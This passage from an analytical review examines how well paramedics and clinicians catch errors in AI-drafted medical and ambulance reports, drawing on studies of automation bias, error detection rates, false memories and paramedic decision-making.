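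### Handwritten reports have errors too

Generated reports should be compared with the records crews write themselves, which also contain errors. Luo and colleagues cite a 1999 article which reported that nearly 40% of fields in ambulance records contained missing or incorrect information. *Tele-EMS physicians improve life-threatening conditions during prehospital emergency missions* summarises earlier studies in which crews adequately documented the patient's breathing rate in only 10% to 40% of cases. Crews do much better on some items. *A retrospective quality assessment of pre-hospital emergency medical documentation*, a study of road accidents in Norway, found the patient's name and date of birth in more than 97% of ambulance records.

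These figures mostly concern missing information, because researchers can count empty fields without knowing what happened on the call. Counting wrong entries requires an independent record. *The effect of nursing participation*, a study of critical care in a Chinese hospital, counted wrong and missing data separately. Of 500 paper records, 35 contained wrong data and 78 had missing data. After the hospital introduced a system that took readings directly from the monitors, 7 of 450 records contained wrong data and 16 had missing data. This supports automatic transfer of vital signs, which involves neither speech recognition nor a language model.

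AI scribes do less well in direct comparisons with human writers. In EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*, 30 raters who did not know who had written each note preferred notes by 18 human note takers to notes by 11 AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's own study that found invented content in 31% of notes by the vendor's scribe and 20% of notes that physicians wrote about the same visits. The 20% figure suggests that people also write things nobody said, or that the vendor's raters defined invented content very broadly.

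None of this research compares generated and human-written reports of the same ambulance calls. Stark has seen documentation get worse, sometimes significantly, at ambulance agencies that adopted AI narratives, but gives no figures. Generated reports may still contain fewer errors overall, especially where crews now leave many fields blank.

A doctor who sees that a breathing rate is missing from the record knows to measure it, but may not if the record gives an invented rate of 16 breaths a minute. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the errors that scribes made when they lacked a patient's name or sex were invented answers where the note should have marked a gap. A generated report can therefore look more complete than a handwritten one and be harder to correct.

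People can also fill gaps in a report with plausible details. A paramedic may type "lungs clear" out of habit when nobody has listened to the patient's chest, and the hospital will have no way to tell. But the paramedic can know this while typing, and can still delete the phrase or examine the patient. When software inserts the phrase, the paramedic has to notice it first and then ask whether anyone did the examination.

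## How well clinicians catch errors in drafts written for them

A draft report has dozens of statements to check, unlike a suggested diagnosis. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), generated clinic notes contained an average of 36.9 separate claims, compared with 19.1 in notes written by clinicians. Someone reviewing a generated note may therefore have to check nearly twice as many statements as they would have written.

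Even a low error rate per sentence can produce many faulty drafts. The same paper cites an evaluation that found invented content in 1.47% of nearly 13,000 generated sentences. If such errors occurred at random, a 20-sentence draft would have about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one.

The fourth premise is that people who check a draft fail in the same way as people who judge advice. This is true only if reviewers miss errors they could have caught, and do so because they relied on the draft instead of doing their own checking. There is good evidence that reviewers miss errors, but much less evidence about why.

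### Verification complexity

Some statements take more work to check than others. A paramedic may need only the drug log to check a dose, but checking that the patient's pain eased after the second dose requires the times of both doses, the pain scores and some memory of what the patient said.

Verification complexity is the difficulty of checking whether a machine's output is correct. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, rated it for the tasks in 40 studies of people working with automation. They found automation bias even when people had only one task, although most human-factors researchers then believed it occurred only when people had several tasks to do at once. The single tasks where it occurred typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and were hard to verify. A paramedic who has nothing to do after handover but review the draft could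 therefore still show automation bias.

The review is weaker evidence that verification complexity causes the bias. Only six of the 40 studies came from healthcare, and few reported whether automation bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. The hard-to-verify tasks were also mostly diagnostic, so the kind of task might explain the pattern.

The prescribing experiment described earlier tested complexity more directly. Some cases listed three medicines and three other facts about the patient that might make a medicine unsafe, while others listed eight medicines and nine such facts. Lyell and colleagues found that the added complexity made no difference to errors from automation bias. A later analysis of the same experiment found that students who missed the unsafe medicine had experienced less mental effort than those who caught it. This does not fit the idea that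 people rely on a machine because they are overloaded. The students who missed it may have found the task easy because they were not checking much.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) used the experiment's computer logs to measure how much students checked for themselves. They spent 34% of their time in the drug reference without alerts, 27% with faulty alerts and 18% with correct ones. They were also less likely to look up the unsafe medicine when the faulty software had failed to flag it than when they had no software. This is direct evidence that the alerts replaced some of the students' own checking.

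Students spent only slightly longer checking long lists than short ones. They spent 34% of their time in the reference when a list had three medicines and 20% when it had eight. Given the typical time per case, that is roughly 55 and 63 seconds, or 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. The calculation is rough because the percentages cover only cases in which students opened the reference. But if paramedics behave similarly, a draft with twice as many statements will get about half as much attention per statement.

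Among students who opened the reference that contradicted a false alert, 46% still followed the alert. A paramedic could likewise read the relevant line of the transcript and fail to notice that the draft contradicts it.

### Physicians reviewing replies to patients

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published an experiment in which physicians reviewed text that an AI system had drafted for them. The participants were 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics and other sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician read 18 messages from fictional patients, along with a draft reply to each that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*:

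- One misspelt the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed four faulty drafts and, on average, missed the errors in about two-thirds of them. At least 13 physicians missed each error. Only one corrected all four drafts, so the other 19 each sent at least one reply with an error in it.

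Five physicians noticed the problem in the reply about the child, which was fairly typical. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians caught about a quarter to a third of both the factual errors and the missing warnings. Automated checkers, by contrast, notice wrong statements more easily than missing ones.

The experiment had too few drafts of each kind for the similar rates to be strong evidence that the two kinds of error are equally easy to find. The symptoms in the patient's message could also have prompted the physicians to think of the missing warning. A paramedic whose draft leaves out a penicillin allergy may have no such prompt.

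Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, at most nine people, sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed the error in each draft, so at least four edited the draft but left the error in place.

Physicians thought well of the drafts when the researchers surveyed them after the task:

| Statement about the drafts | Physicians who agreed |
|---|---|
| They were helpful | 95% |
| They were trustworthy | 90% |
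| They reduced mental workload | 80% |
| They were safe to use | 75% |
| They were empathetic | 75% |
| They were accurate | 70% |

At least four of the 20 physicians must have called the drafts trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate. Perhaps they trusted the drafts as a starting point and expected to correct them, in which case most of them overestimated how well they would do so.

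### Automation bias or poor proofreading?

The experiment had no group of physicians who wrote replies from scratch, so it cannot show how many of the errors came from relying on the drafts. A physician who had not kept up with the vaccination guidance might have given the same outdated advice unaided. A physician replying about the sick child without a draft might have thought of diabetes at once, or might also have suspected a stomach bug.

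The misspelt medicine in the sent message, by contrast, almost certainly came from the draft, because few physicians would have misspelt it that way themselves. But people also overlook spelling mistakes in their own writing and in text from colleagues. A physician who read the whole draft carefully could still have missed this one through poor proofreading rather than automation bias.

Medical Economics reports that, besides automation bias, the research team proposed confirmation bias, tiredness and a failure to think of other diagnoses once the draft had offered a plausible one. The team also suggested that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. The experiment could not separate these explanations or show whether physicians would have been more careful with drafts from a colleague. Polished writing might make a draft more persuasive, but *Augmentation or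 erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether it makes automation bias more likely.

The experiment is better evidence of over-trust. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, and physicians could have caught the errors from the patient's message, their own knowledge or a quick search. Yet most physicians sent most of the faulty replies, and three-quarters considered the drafts safe. Regardless of what they would have written on their own, they relied on the drafts more than their accuracy justified.

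The two-thirds miss rate may not apply to paramedics checking their reports. The study's patients were fictional, and two of the four errors were failures of medical judgment, so the task partly involved judging advice. A paramedic mostly has to decide whether a report matches a call they attended, which may be easier while the call is fresh in their memory.

### Detection rates in other documents

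Doctors were already proofreading machine-made text before language models could write notes. Radiologists, for example, have long dictated their reports to speech-recognition software and corrected the result. A dropped word in such a report can reverse a finding, as when "no fracture" becomes "fracture".

In a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, 12 radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone. They found 61.8% on average, with individual rates ranging from 42% to 92%. A service that knows only its average detection rate could therefore be unaware that some staff catch nearly every error and others miss more than half. The errors in the study were also easier to find than many in ambulance reports, where a sentence can read well but omit a fact.

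In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied that harder problem by asking clinicians to find important content missing from machine-written medical summaries, with the source text beside them. Without help from the software the team was testing, the clinicians found 50.4% of the missing content. The study was preliminary, with three clinicians and 75 reviews.

The clinicians checking the drafts may have left some missing details unreported because they thought them unimportant. Two clinicians who independently marked what was missing from summaries in the same project agreed only partly, with an F1 score of 0.72 for notes of clinic conversations (1 would be perfect agreement). Fox and colleagues, however, regard 50.4% as an optimistic upper bound, because the clinicians checking the drafts had the source in front of them. Paramedics who have only their memory and a few handwritten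 notes may find less.

Two physicians in another study, MEDEC, did better, correctly judging whether a medical text contained an error for 81% and 69% of the texts. But these figures include error-free texts that the physicians correctly passed, so they are not detection rates.

None of these studies tested what happens when a fact is missing from one part of a document but appears in another. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they traced in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. A patient's allergy might be missing from an ambulance narrative but recorded in a field of the chart, and a paramedic who remembers seeing it there might not notice the omission.

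### What light editing can show

The experiments used fictional patients or documents from outside the reviewers' own work. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe in their own clinics for two months in 2024. It drafted 7,545 notes, and the physicians assessed 356 of them for errors, usually later the same day. They reported no concerns about 68% of those they assessed.

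| Problem in the draft | Notes affected | Notes where it could cause serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Left-out fact | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Invented content | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Real information recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Possible bias against a group of patients | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Some notes had more than one problem. Nineteen notes (5.3%) contained an error that a physician thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. Omissions were more common than invented content, but a larger share of the invented content was potentially serious.

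Taylor and colleagues, who report the pilot, also obtained the scribe company's figures on how much physicians edited 960 of the notes. Physicians typically changed 9% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

These figures could mean that the physicians barely checked the drafts, or that they read carefully and most of the drafts were good. The physicians found no fault with about two-thirds of the notes they assessed, so they could have left far more than 14.9% untouched without missing anything. Serious errors can also take little editing to fix. Correcting "has diabetes" to "does not have diabetes" changes three words, which is less than 1% of a 400-word note.

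Heavy editing is equally poor evidence of careful checking. The ear, nose and throat specialists reported no concerns in any of the 26 notes they assessed, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the notes with editing data, compared with 8% for family physicians. Only three of these specialists took part, but their edits probably reflected their writing preferences more than errors in the notes. In the message experiment, too, some physicians rewrote parts of a faulty reply and left the error in.

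An ambulance service that monitors how much its crews edit could therefore misjudge how carefully they check their drafts. A paramedic may check every line and find nothing to change, or spend five minutes improving the style of a narrative that records the wrong drug. If editing falls over several months, crews may have become complacent or the software may have improved. Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in editing as an early sign of lower vigilance, which seems reasonable if the service then checks a sample of reports against other evidence.

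The pilot does not give a detection rate, because nobody else checked the drafts for errors the physicians had missed. The physicians had also volunteered to try the scribe and knew they were assessing its drafts, so they may have read these drafts more closely than the thousands they did not assess.

### Errors that survive signature

The studies provide two figures that together give a rough estimate of how many faulty records clinicians sign. If each faulty draft contains one error that matters, then

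share of signed reports with an error = share of drafts with an error × share of errors missed

In the UC Davis pilot, 5.3% of drafts had a potentially serious error. If reviewers miss about half of such errors, as the clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues did with omitted content, about 27 in every 1,000 signed notes would still contain one. If they miss two-thirds, as in the message experiment, about 35 would.

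The table shows how the result changes with each figure. The middle row uses the share of notes in which Fox and colleagues verified at least one error when they audited three scribes. The 60% in the last row is invented, to show what might happen if ambulance noise made drafts much worse.

| Drafts with an error | Reviewers miss 10% | Reviewers miss 50% | Reviewers miss 67% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% (potentially serious errors, UC Davis) | 0.5% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
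| 31.3% (verified errors, three-scribe audit) | 3.1% | 15.7% | 20.9% |
| 60% (invented) | 6.0% | 30.0% | 40.0% |

A miss rate of 10% is close to that of the best radiologist in the study by Shen and colleagues. Halving either the software's error rate or the reviewers' miss rate halves the number of errors that survive review, so better software and better checking can be equally effective. But raising the detection rate from one-third to one-half removes only a quarter of the surviving errors, because the miss rate falls from 67% to 50%.

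No one knows how often drafts of ambulance reports contain errors, or how many of those errors paramedics catch. Noise and overlapping speech could make the drafts worse than those in clinics. Paramedics may catch more errors than the physicians in the message experiment because they were on the call, or fewer because they review the report hours later. With the values in the table, the share of signed reports with an error could be from 0.5% to 40%, which is too wide a range for a service to judge whether its reports are safe.

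The 5.3% estimate could also be too low, even for clinics, because it includes only errors that physicians noticed. If they noticed only half of the drafts with a serious error, the true share would be 10.6%. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of generated notes, while an automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed many errors, or the software may have flagged things that did not matter.

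Faulty drafts can also contain several errors. If a draft has three and the reviewer has an even chance of catching each one, the reviewer would catch all three in 12.5% of such drafts (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and at least one error would remain in the other 87.5%. For reviewers who miss half of the errors, the figure in the middle row of the table would then rise from 15.7% to about 27%.

The calculation treats the quality of the drafts and the care of the reviewer as independent, but people may check less as software improves. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, models this with a formula from search theory:

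detection rate = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*k*)

Here *t* is the time spent checking and *k* is the average time it takes to find an error. If *k* is two minutes, a reviewer finds 39% of errors in one minute, 63% in two and 86% in four.

In Lijo's model, a sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would cost more time than it is likely to save later. If the reviewer knows how often drafts are wrong, and they are wrong often enough to be worth checking, the share of finished documents with an error is

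surviving errors = *k* ÷ (time an uncaught error costs later − time it takes to fix now)

The share of drafts with an error does not appear in this formula. In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if it gets through, so 0.85% of documents end up with an error. If 10% of drafts are wrong, the reviewer checks each for about 12 minutes. If better software reduces this to 5%, the reviewer checks each for about nine minutes, and 0.85% of documents still end up with an error. The finished documents become more accurate only if fewer than 0.85% of drafts have an error, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

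Over-trust lets more errors through. In the model, a reviewer who still does some checking but believes drafts are wrong a tenth as often as they are will let through ten times as many errors. Lijo tested something similar with an AI reviewer checking figures in business briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

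Neither the model nor the AI reviewer shows how paramedics would behave. Few crews know their software's error rate, and a paramedic may never hear about the harm an uncaught error causes at the hospital. A crew that has to do the checking but doesn't bear the consequences of mistakes has reason to check less than Lijo's ideal reviewer, even if it doesn't overestimate the software's accuracy.

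## Reviewers who were present, who have forgotten, or who were never there

The fifth premise is that the reviewer often lacks the knowledge to catch an error. A reviewer willing to check a line still needs something to compare it with, and for much of an ambulance report that can only be somebody's memory of the call. Whether the premise is true therefore depends on who reads the draft and how long after the call they read it.

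### What the attending paramedic remembers

Crews often finish their reports late. Ambulance staff in *Understanding the Effect of Electronic Prehospital Medical Records in Ambulances* put off documentation when a patient's life was in danger or the drive to hospital was short. According to *The Effects of Integrated IT Support on the Prehospital Stroke Process*, crews often do most of the final documentation after handover, from rough notes. One crew described working out times by starting from the dispatch time and guessing how long things had taken. Hedderson, Courtney and colleagues (2026), in *Canadian Paramedic User Requirements for Speech Recognition-Aided Documentation*, warn that a report finished after another call depends on recall and may be less accurate. The gap between a call and the paramedic's review of its report may therefore be longest for the sickest patients.

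Stress can also distort what they report. In *The Impact of Stress on Paramedic Performance During Simulated Critical Events* (LeBlanc, Regehr and colleagues, 2012), 22 advanced care paramedics treated a simulated patient in a low-stress and a high-stress scenario. *PTSD, Acute Stress, Performance and Decision-Making in Emergency Service Workers* (Regehr and LeBlanc, 2017) describes the set-up. The patient was a mannequin with chest pain in an ambulance simulator. In the high-stress scenario, the researchers turned the monitor alarms up to full volume and kept radio chatter going, while an actor playing the patient's distressed partner challenged the paramedics' decisions. The paramedics wrote a report after each scenario.

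After the stressful scenario, the study's 22 participants reported more things that had not happened, but they did not leave out significantly more of what had. Hou and colleagues cite the study as evidence that stress reduces recall of a case. The published results point instead to false additions, although a study this small could have missed a modest increase in omissions.

If a stressed paramedic wrongly remembers that someone listened to the patient's chest, an invented "lungs clear" in the draft will seem correct. LeBlanc and colleagues did not test this, because their paramedics wrote their own reports. The study is also an argument for the software, because the paramedics invented content without help from a machine, and a recording of the call might have contradicted some of it.

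Memory is also unreliable for times. In *Real-time tablet-based resuscitation documentation by the team leader*, people who entered events on a tablet during a resuscitation were off by a median of 38 seconds, compared with 2 minutes 51 seconds for those who used the hospital's own records system. A paramedic has less reason to accept a time that a language model inferred from conversation than one from a monitor, but the two may look identical in the draft.

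### Recognising a false line and recalling a missing one

A false statement can prompt the reviewer to remember what the patient said. Someone who reads "no known allergies" may remember that the patient mentioned penicillin. If the draft leaves out allergies, the reviewer has to remember the penicillin unprompted and then notice that it is missing. Biro suggests that omissions may be the hardest errors to find for this reason, particularly once the reviewer has seen several more patients, but did not test this.

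Psychologists call the first task recognition and the second recall. An experiment in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026) gives some idea of the gap between them. Participants watched four short videos of similar surveillance missions, then heard another person's account of the first mission and took three memory tests on it. The figures below are for details that the account mentioned only vaguely, among participants who received no warning about errors.

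| Test | Details correct |
|---|---|
| Write down everything you remember | 27% |
| Answer a specific question | 37% |
| Choose from six answers | 59% |

Guessing would produce a score of about 17% on the last test. The tests also always came in this order, so the earlier ones may have helped participants with the later ones. Choosing an answer from a list also differs from spotting a false line in a paragraph. Even so, participants seem to have known many details that they did not recall unprompted.

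If paramedics are similar, they will miss more omissions than false statements. A blank form gives some protection because headings such as "allergies" prompt them for facts whose absence they might not notice in a smooth narrative. The facts that scribes tend to omit may also be hard to recall. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, scribes most often omitted social and psychological context, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported. A patient's statement that he did not hit his head is easy to forget because it led to no action at the time.

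In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, physicians noticed some omissions when they assessed drafts of their own recent consultations. Reviewers who were present can therefore supply missing facts from memory, at least within hours of the event.

### How a wrong draft can change the memory used to check it

People who witness an event and then receive a wrong account of it sometimes report details from the account as if they had seen them. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect and have replicated it in hundreds of experiments. In the experiments most like reviewing a report, people read altered versions of their own statements.

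Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping. Participants rated their agreement with 20 statements about it, such as that the older man wore glasses. An experimenter then secretly changed three of each person's answers using stickers, and a colleague asked the participant to explain the altered answers. Participants corrected 61% of them, often apologising for misreading the question, and accepted the other 39%.

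In a final questionnaire, participants shifted towards the alteration on 68% of the altered answers they had accepted, but changed only 19% of the answers that nobody had altered. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because people may have accepted alterations mainly where their memory was already weak. They had also just defended the false answers aloud, and some may have repeated them to seem consistent.

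Even a correction may not restore the original memory. When participants corrected an altered answer, 64% of their new marks were closer to the alteration than their original marks had been. Some of this shift could be an artefact of the scale, because a mark near the end has little room to move away from the alteration. But a paramedic who knows that "one hour" of chest pain is wrong could similarly change it to three hours when the patient had said four.

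Cochran (2015), in *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory*, reduced the problem of weak memories by altering answers at random and counting every altered answer, whether or not the participant had accepted it. In this online experiment, 180 students watched a slideshow of a theft and answered ten questions on 15-point scales. They later reviewed their answers, three of which Cochran had shifted by four points. On a final test, their answers to those three questions had moved about one point towards the altered answers, while their other answers showed no overall shift.

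Half of Cochran's students believed they were reading another participant's answers, but this did not protect them from the errors. One analysis found that their answers changed more than those of students who thought they were reading their own, while another found no difference. Paramedics might therefore absorb errors from a draft even if they never think of it as their own account.

Machines can also deliver misinformation. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then tested their memory of five details. Before the test, some answered questions that contained false information about those details.

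| What came before the memory test | False memories |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% |
| Misleading questions in a written survey | 21.6% |
| The same questions from a scripted chatbot | 26.8% |
| The same questions from a language model that also commented on the answers | 36.4% |

The scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ significantly, so there is no clear sign that people trust false information more because it comes from a machine. The language model had the largest effect, but the researchers had instructed it to agree with people's answers and reinforce them, which report-drafting software does not normally do. The false memories that the language model produced were just as common a week later.

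None of these experiments tested a machine-written summary of an event the reader had taken part in. A typical draft also contains many correct statements, which can strengthen memory. In Smołka and Rubínová's experiment, unwarned participants answered 50% of specific questions correctly when the other person's account had repeated the detail accurately, compared with 37% when it had been vague. After a wrong detail, they were correct 35% to 39% of the time. Reading a mostly accurate draft could therefore improve a paramedic's overall memory of the call but also plant a few false details.

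Wrong details may be more convincing if they come from a similar call. Unwarned participants repeated the account's wrong details in 11% of their answers to specific questions when the details came from one of the other missions, and in 6% when they were entirely new. A paramedic who has treated three patients with chest pain in one night might accept an allergy in the third patient's draft because the first patient had it.

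If reading a transcript changes a paramedic's memory, the change matters most after the first reading. In the Seattle pilot, a paramedic who accepts a wrong line in the transcript may remember the event differently when they go on to check the template. If a hospital doctor later phones to ask about that line, the paramedic may sincerely confirm something they learned from the draft.

The paramedic may also forget which parts of the report they supplied. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, asked 184 people to think of ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, participants were asked where each idea and sentence had come from. When they had thought of an idea themselves but used the chatbot to write the sentence, their odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 86% lower than when they had done both alone. The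 study tested memory for authorship rather than for events, but a paramedic might have the same difficulty if a lawyer asked whether a sentence came from their own recollection.

### What the other readers can compare

Even two people on the same call know different parts of it. Clinicians told Hou and colleagues that one crew member typically assesses and treats the patient while the other talks to the family and takes personal details. The paramedic who signs the report may know exactly which drugs they gave but not have heard what the patient's wife said about his medicines. A reviewer can therefore have witnessed only some of what the report describes.

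| Reader | What they can compare the text with | An error they could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Crewmate who drove | Memory of the scene | A wrong pain score from the journey |
| Paramedic reading the transcript of the emergency call | The patient and witnesses on arrival, and the dispatcher's notes | A wrong time of collapse, if the caller has left |
| Quality reviewer | Chart fields, and monitor and drug logs | A false denial that appears in both the chart and the narrative |
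| Hospital clinician | The patient, test results and the spoken handover | A wrong account of how the crew found the patient |

Paramedics who read a call transcript have often learned to doubt what they are told before they reach the patient. Nineteen of the 25 clinicians whom Hou and colleagues interviewed expected information to become distorted between the caller and the crew. One had gone to calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Crews can correct such errors by looking at the patient, but they may not know whether the caller, the dispatcher or the software made the mistake. An error in the recorded time of collapse is harder to catch because the patient's condition may not contradict it.

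Hospital clinicians have the patient in front of them, but they may not read the report. For *Physician Attitudes on Integration of Prehospital Patient Care Report*, Smith, Given and colleagues (2025) surveyed emergency and internal medicine physicians at a Californian hospital before and after it linked ambulance reports to its own records. Beforehand, 71% of 66 respondents said physicians in their department read the written report for at most a fifth of ambulance patients. Six months afterwards, physicians said they consulted the reports more often, but reported no significant increase in basing important treatment decisions on them.

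Smith and colleagues suggest that physicians may not trust the crew's assessments, may not have changed their habits, or may find that the reports agree with what they already know. Another obstacle, which Hedderson and colleagues note, is that the report is not always available when emergency department staff make their decisions. An error that nobody reads on the first day does no harm then, but it also goes uncorrected, and a ward doctor may rely on it later.

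Comparing the report with what the crew said aloud also has limits. *Usage of documented pre-hospital observations in secondary care* examined 501 Norwegian cases and found that only 53% of selected items in the ambulance records also appeared in the emergency call centre's records, which drew on the crew's radio or telephone report. A hospital doctor therefore could not assume that an item in the written report was false just because it was unfamiliar.

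Reviewers who were not present can still catch errors about a patient if they have a good source. Reviewers in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* compared machine-written summaries with the original notes. They found a negative examination recorded as positive, a smoking history for someone who had never smoked, and 11 cases of invented follow-up arrangements. None of these would look odd to a reader without the notes. However, clinicians in the study by Bedi and colleagues found only about half of the missing content, even with the source text beside them.

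### Whether absence makes a reader more careful

No study seems to have given the same drafts to people who were present at the call and people who were not. Reviewers who were absent could have advantages. They have to read what the draft says, whereas a paramedic who attended may skim it because they think they know what happened. They also have no memory of the call for the draft to distort, and they know that they were not there.

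But a reader can be cautious without knowing which line is wrong. Smołka and Rubínová warned half of their participants that other people's accounts can contain mistakes. In the multiple-choice test, the warning reduced participants' acceptance of entirely new wrong details from about 25% to 16%. It did not significantly change their acceptance of wrong details from the other missions or increase their correct answers. A cautious quality reviewer could likewise refuse to rely on an unsupported statement but still not know what the patient had said.

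Caution also does harm if the reader disregards true statements. A hospital doctor who distrusts every ambulance report might repeat an unnecessary test or miss an allergy that the patient can no longer mention. It is better to find independent evidence, which an absent reviewer sometimes has. A quality reviewer with an audio recording is better placed to catch an omitted allergy than a paramedic relying on a six-hour-old memory. The paramedic is usually better placed when the reviewer has no recording or other independent source.

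### What the decision-support studies can predict

A simple formula separates a lack of evidence from a failure to use it:

detection rate = *a* × *u*

Here *a* is the share of errors for which the reviewer has contrary evidence, including their own memory, and *u* is the share of those errors that they catch by using that evidence. In many of the decision-support experiments, *a* was close to 1. Skitka's students had accurate gauges, and Lyell and colleagues' students had a drug reference. When these students accepted wrong advice, it was mostly because *u* was low.

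Suppose a paramedic who reviews a draft straight after a call knows enough to recognize 80% of its errors, and catches half of those. They would catch 40% of all the errors. If they waited six hours and could recognize only 40%, they would catch 20% with the same care. A quality reviewer who knows enough to recognize only 15% could catch at most 15%, however careful they were. These figures are invented, but they show why predicting the number of errors in signed reports requires an estimate of what reviewers know as well as a measure of how careless they are.

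The decision-support studies are most useful for predicting *u* when the paramedic has evidence to check the draft against, such as a clear memory of not giving a drug it names, or a drug log that contradicts a dose. They are less useful for omissions, because the students Lyell and colleagues tested could see the unsafe medicine on their list even when the software failed to flag it, whereas a missing allergy appears nowhere in the draft. The studies also did not test whether accepting one wrong statement weakens the memory needed for a later check.

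They are no basis for predicting what reviewers will do when no contrary evidence remains. Accepting an error in that situation may be over-trust, but it is not automation bias. The fifth premise is therefore true of many reviewers who were not present and of some paramedics who were, especially when facts were left out or the review happens late.

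## What studies of paramedics and police officers show so far

The experiments on wrong machine advice tested students, hospital doctors and other clinicians. There is much less research on ambulance staff, and most of it is on different questions.

In *Dispatch information affects diagnosis in paramedics*, Keene, Pammer and colleagues (2022) tested whether what a crew learns before it arrives affects its diagnosis. They gave written cases to 65 Australian paramedics, with a median of 14 years' experience, and to 83 paramedic students. The cases began with the kind of information a dispatcher passes on. One version made acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, seem likely, and the other made it seem unlikely. Participants formed a first impression under time pressure while doing a second task, then gave a final diagnosis without distraction or hurry.

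Of the paramedics whose information pointed to acute coronary syndrome, 85% gave it as their final diagnosis, compared with 74% of the others. Among paramedics with more than 14 years' experience, the figures were 94% and 67%. In the mammography study, experience gave some protection against wrong suggestions, but here the gap was largest among the most experienced paramedics. This group was at most half of the 65 participants, so its gap of 27 percentage points is a rough estimate.

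This is anchoring on supplied information rather than automation bias, because the information represented a dispatcher's message, not a conclusion reached by software. The information also wasn't wrong, and a message that suggests a heart problem is a reason to think one more likely, so giving it some weight may be sound. Every participant received one version or the other, so the experiment cannot show how many would have erred without any information.

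The result is still relevant to machine-written records, because a transcript of the emergency call could reach the crew at the same stage. If the software transcribed the caller incorrectly, the mistake could shape the crew's first impression of the patient and might then seem familiar when the crew reviewed its own draft.

### Decision support in ambulance work

In *Decision support system in prehospital care* (Andersson Hagiwara, Sjoqvist and colleagues, 2013), 60 ambulance nurses in Sweden treated two simulated patients, one with septic shock and one struggling to breathe. Half the nurses used software that led them through the assessment and suggested treatment, while the other half had the regional guidelines on paper.

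Nurses with the software completed a median of 80% of the recommended steps in each case, compared with 60% for those with paper. They also took almost twice as long, at 10 minutes 19 seconds against 5 minutes 40 seconds for the patient in shock. The extra steps were mostly in the first survey and the medical history. The software made no significant difference to the later examination or the number of recommended treatments given. With the software, the breathless patient waited more than three minutes longer for the drugs that open the airways.

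These nurses followed the software even though it slowed them down, whereas the Copenhagen dispatchers often disregarded correct warnings. But the trial cannot show whether the nurses would have followed bad advice. Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues scored them against the same regional guidelines that the software's advice came from, so following the advice always counted as correct. A nurse who simply obeyed every prompt would have earned the same score as one who thought each prompt through.

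A 2025 trial, *Impact of a Decision-Support Interface on Mental Workload and Stress*, had 35 emergency medical technicians each work through two 12-minute simulations in which they decided which hospital should receive a stroke patient. They had the usual dispatch orders in one simulation and an interface that supported the choice in the other. With the interface, their average rating of mental demand fell from 62.5 to 35.5, and their heart rates also suggested less strain.

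The outcomes were workload, stress and ease of use, and did not include whether the technicians would notice a wrong recommendation. Lower effort could mean that the interface removed needless work, or that people stopped thinking the choice through, as some students in the prescribing experiment may have done. Neither ambulance trial reports what staff did when the software was wrong.

### What ambulance staff want and fear

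Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 clinicians, nine of them paramedics. The clinicians suggested software that would transcribe speech, because talk on a call otherwise leaves no record. They also wanted help recording the times of their actions, which are hard to track when many happen in quick succession. They found report-writing draining and unrewarding, and suggested that software take over parts of it. Six already used AI for work tasks such as documentation and reports.

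Nineteen of the same people worried about inaccuracy and invented content, and seven worried that AI could amplify or hide errors if it worked from incomplete or unreliable information. One technician said software would misunderstand the context when the audio was bad or the scene was combative. Nine raised liability, and one of them said that if the AI is wrong, "I'm still the one who's, you know, held liable for it". Nine feared that staff, especially less experienced ones, would rely on AI too much and lose skills.

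Over-reliance seems to have been mainly a worry about clinical advice. Hou and colleagues matched concerns to the suggested uses, and linked threats to autonomy and expertise, the group that includes over-reliance, to tools for diagnosis, drug doses and treatment protocols. For transcription and report-writing, they listed only legal and technical concerns. If crews think the same way, they may be less wary of a draft narrative than of a suggested diagnosis.

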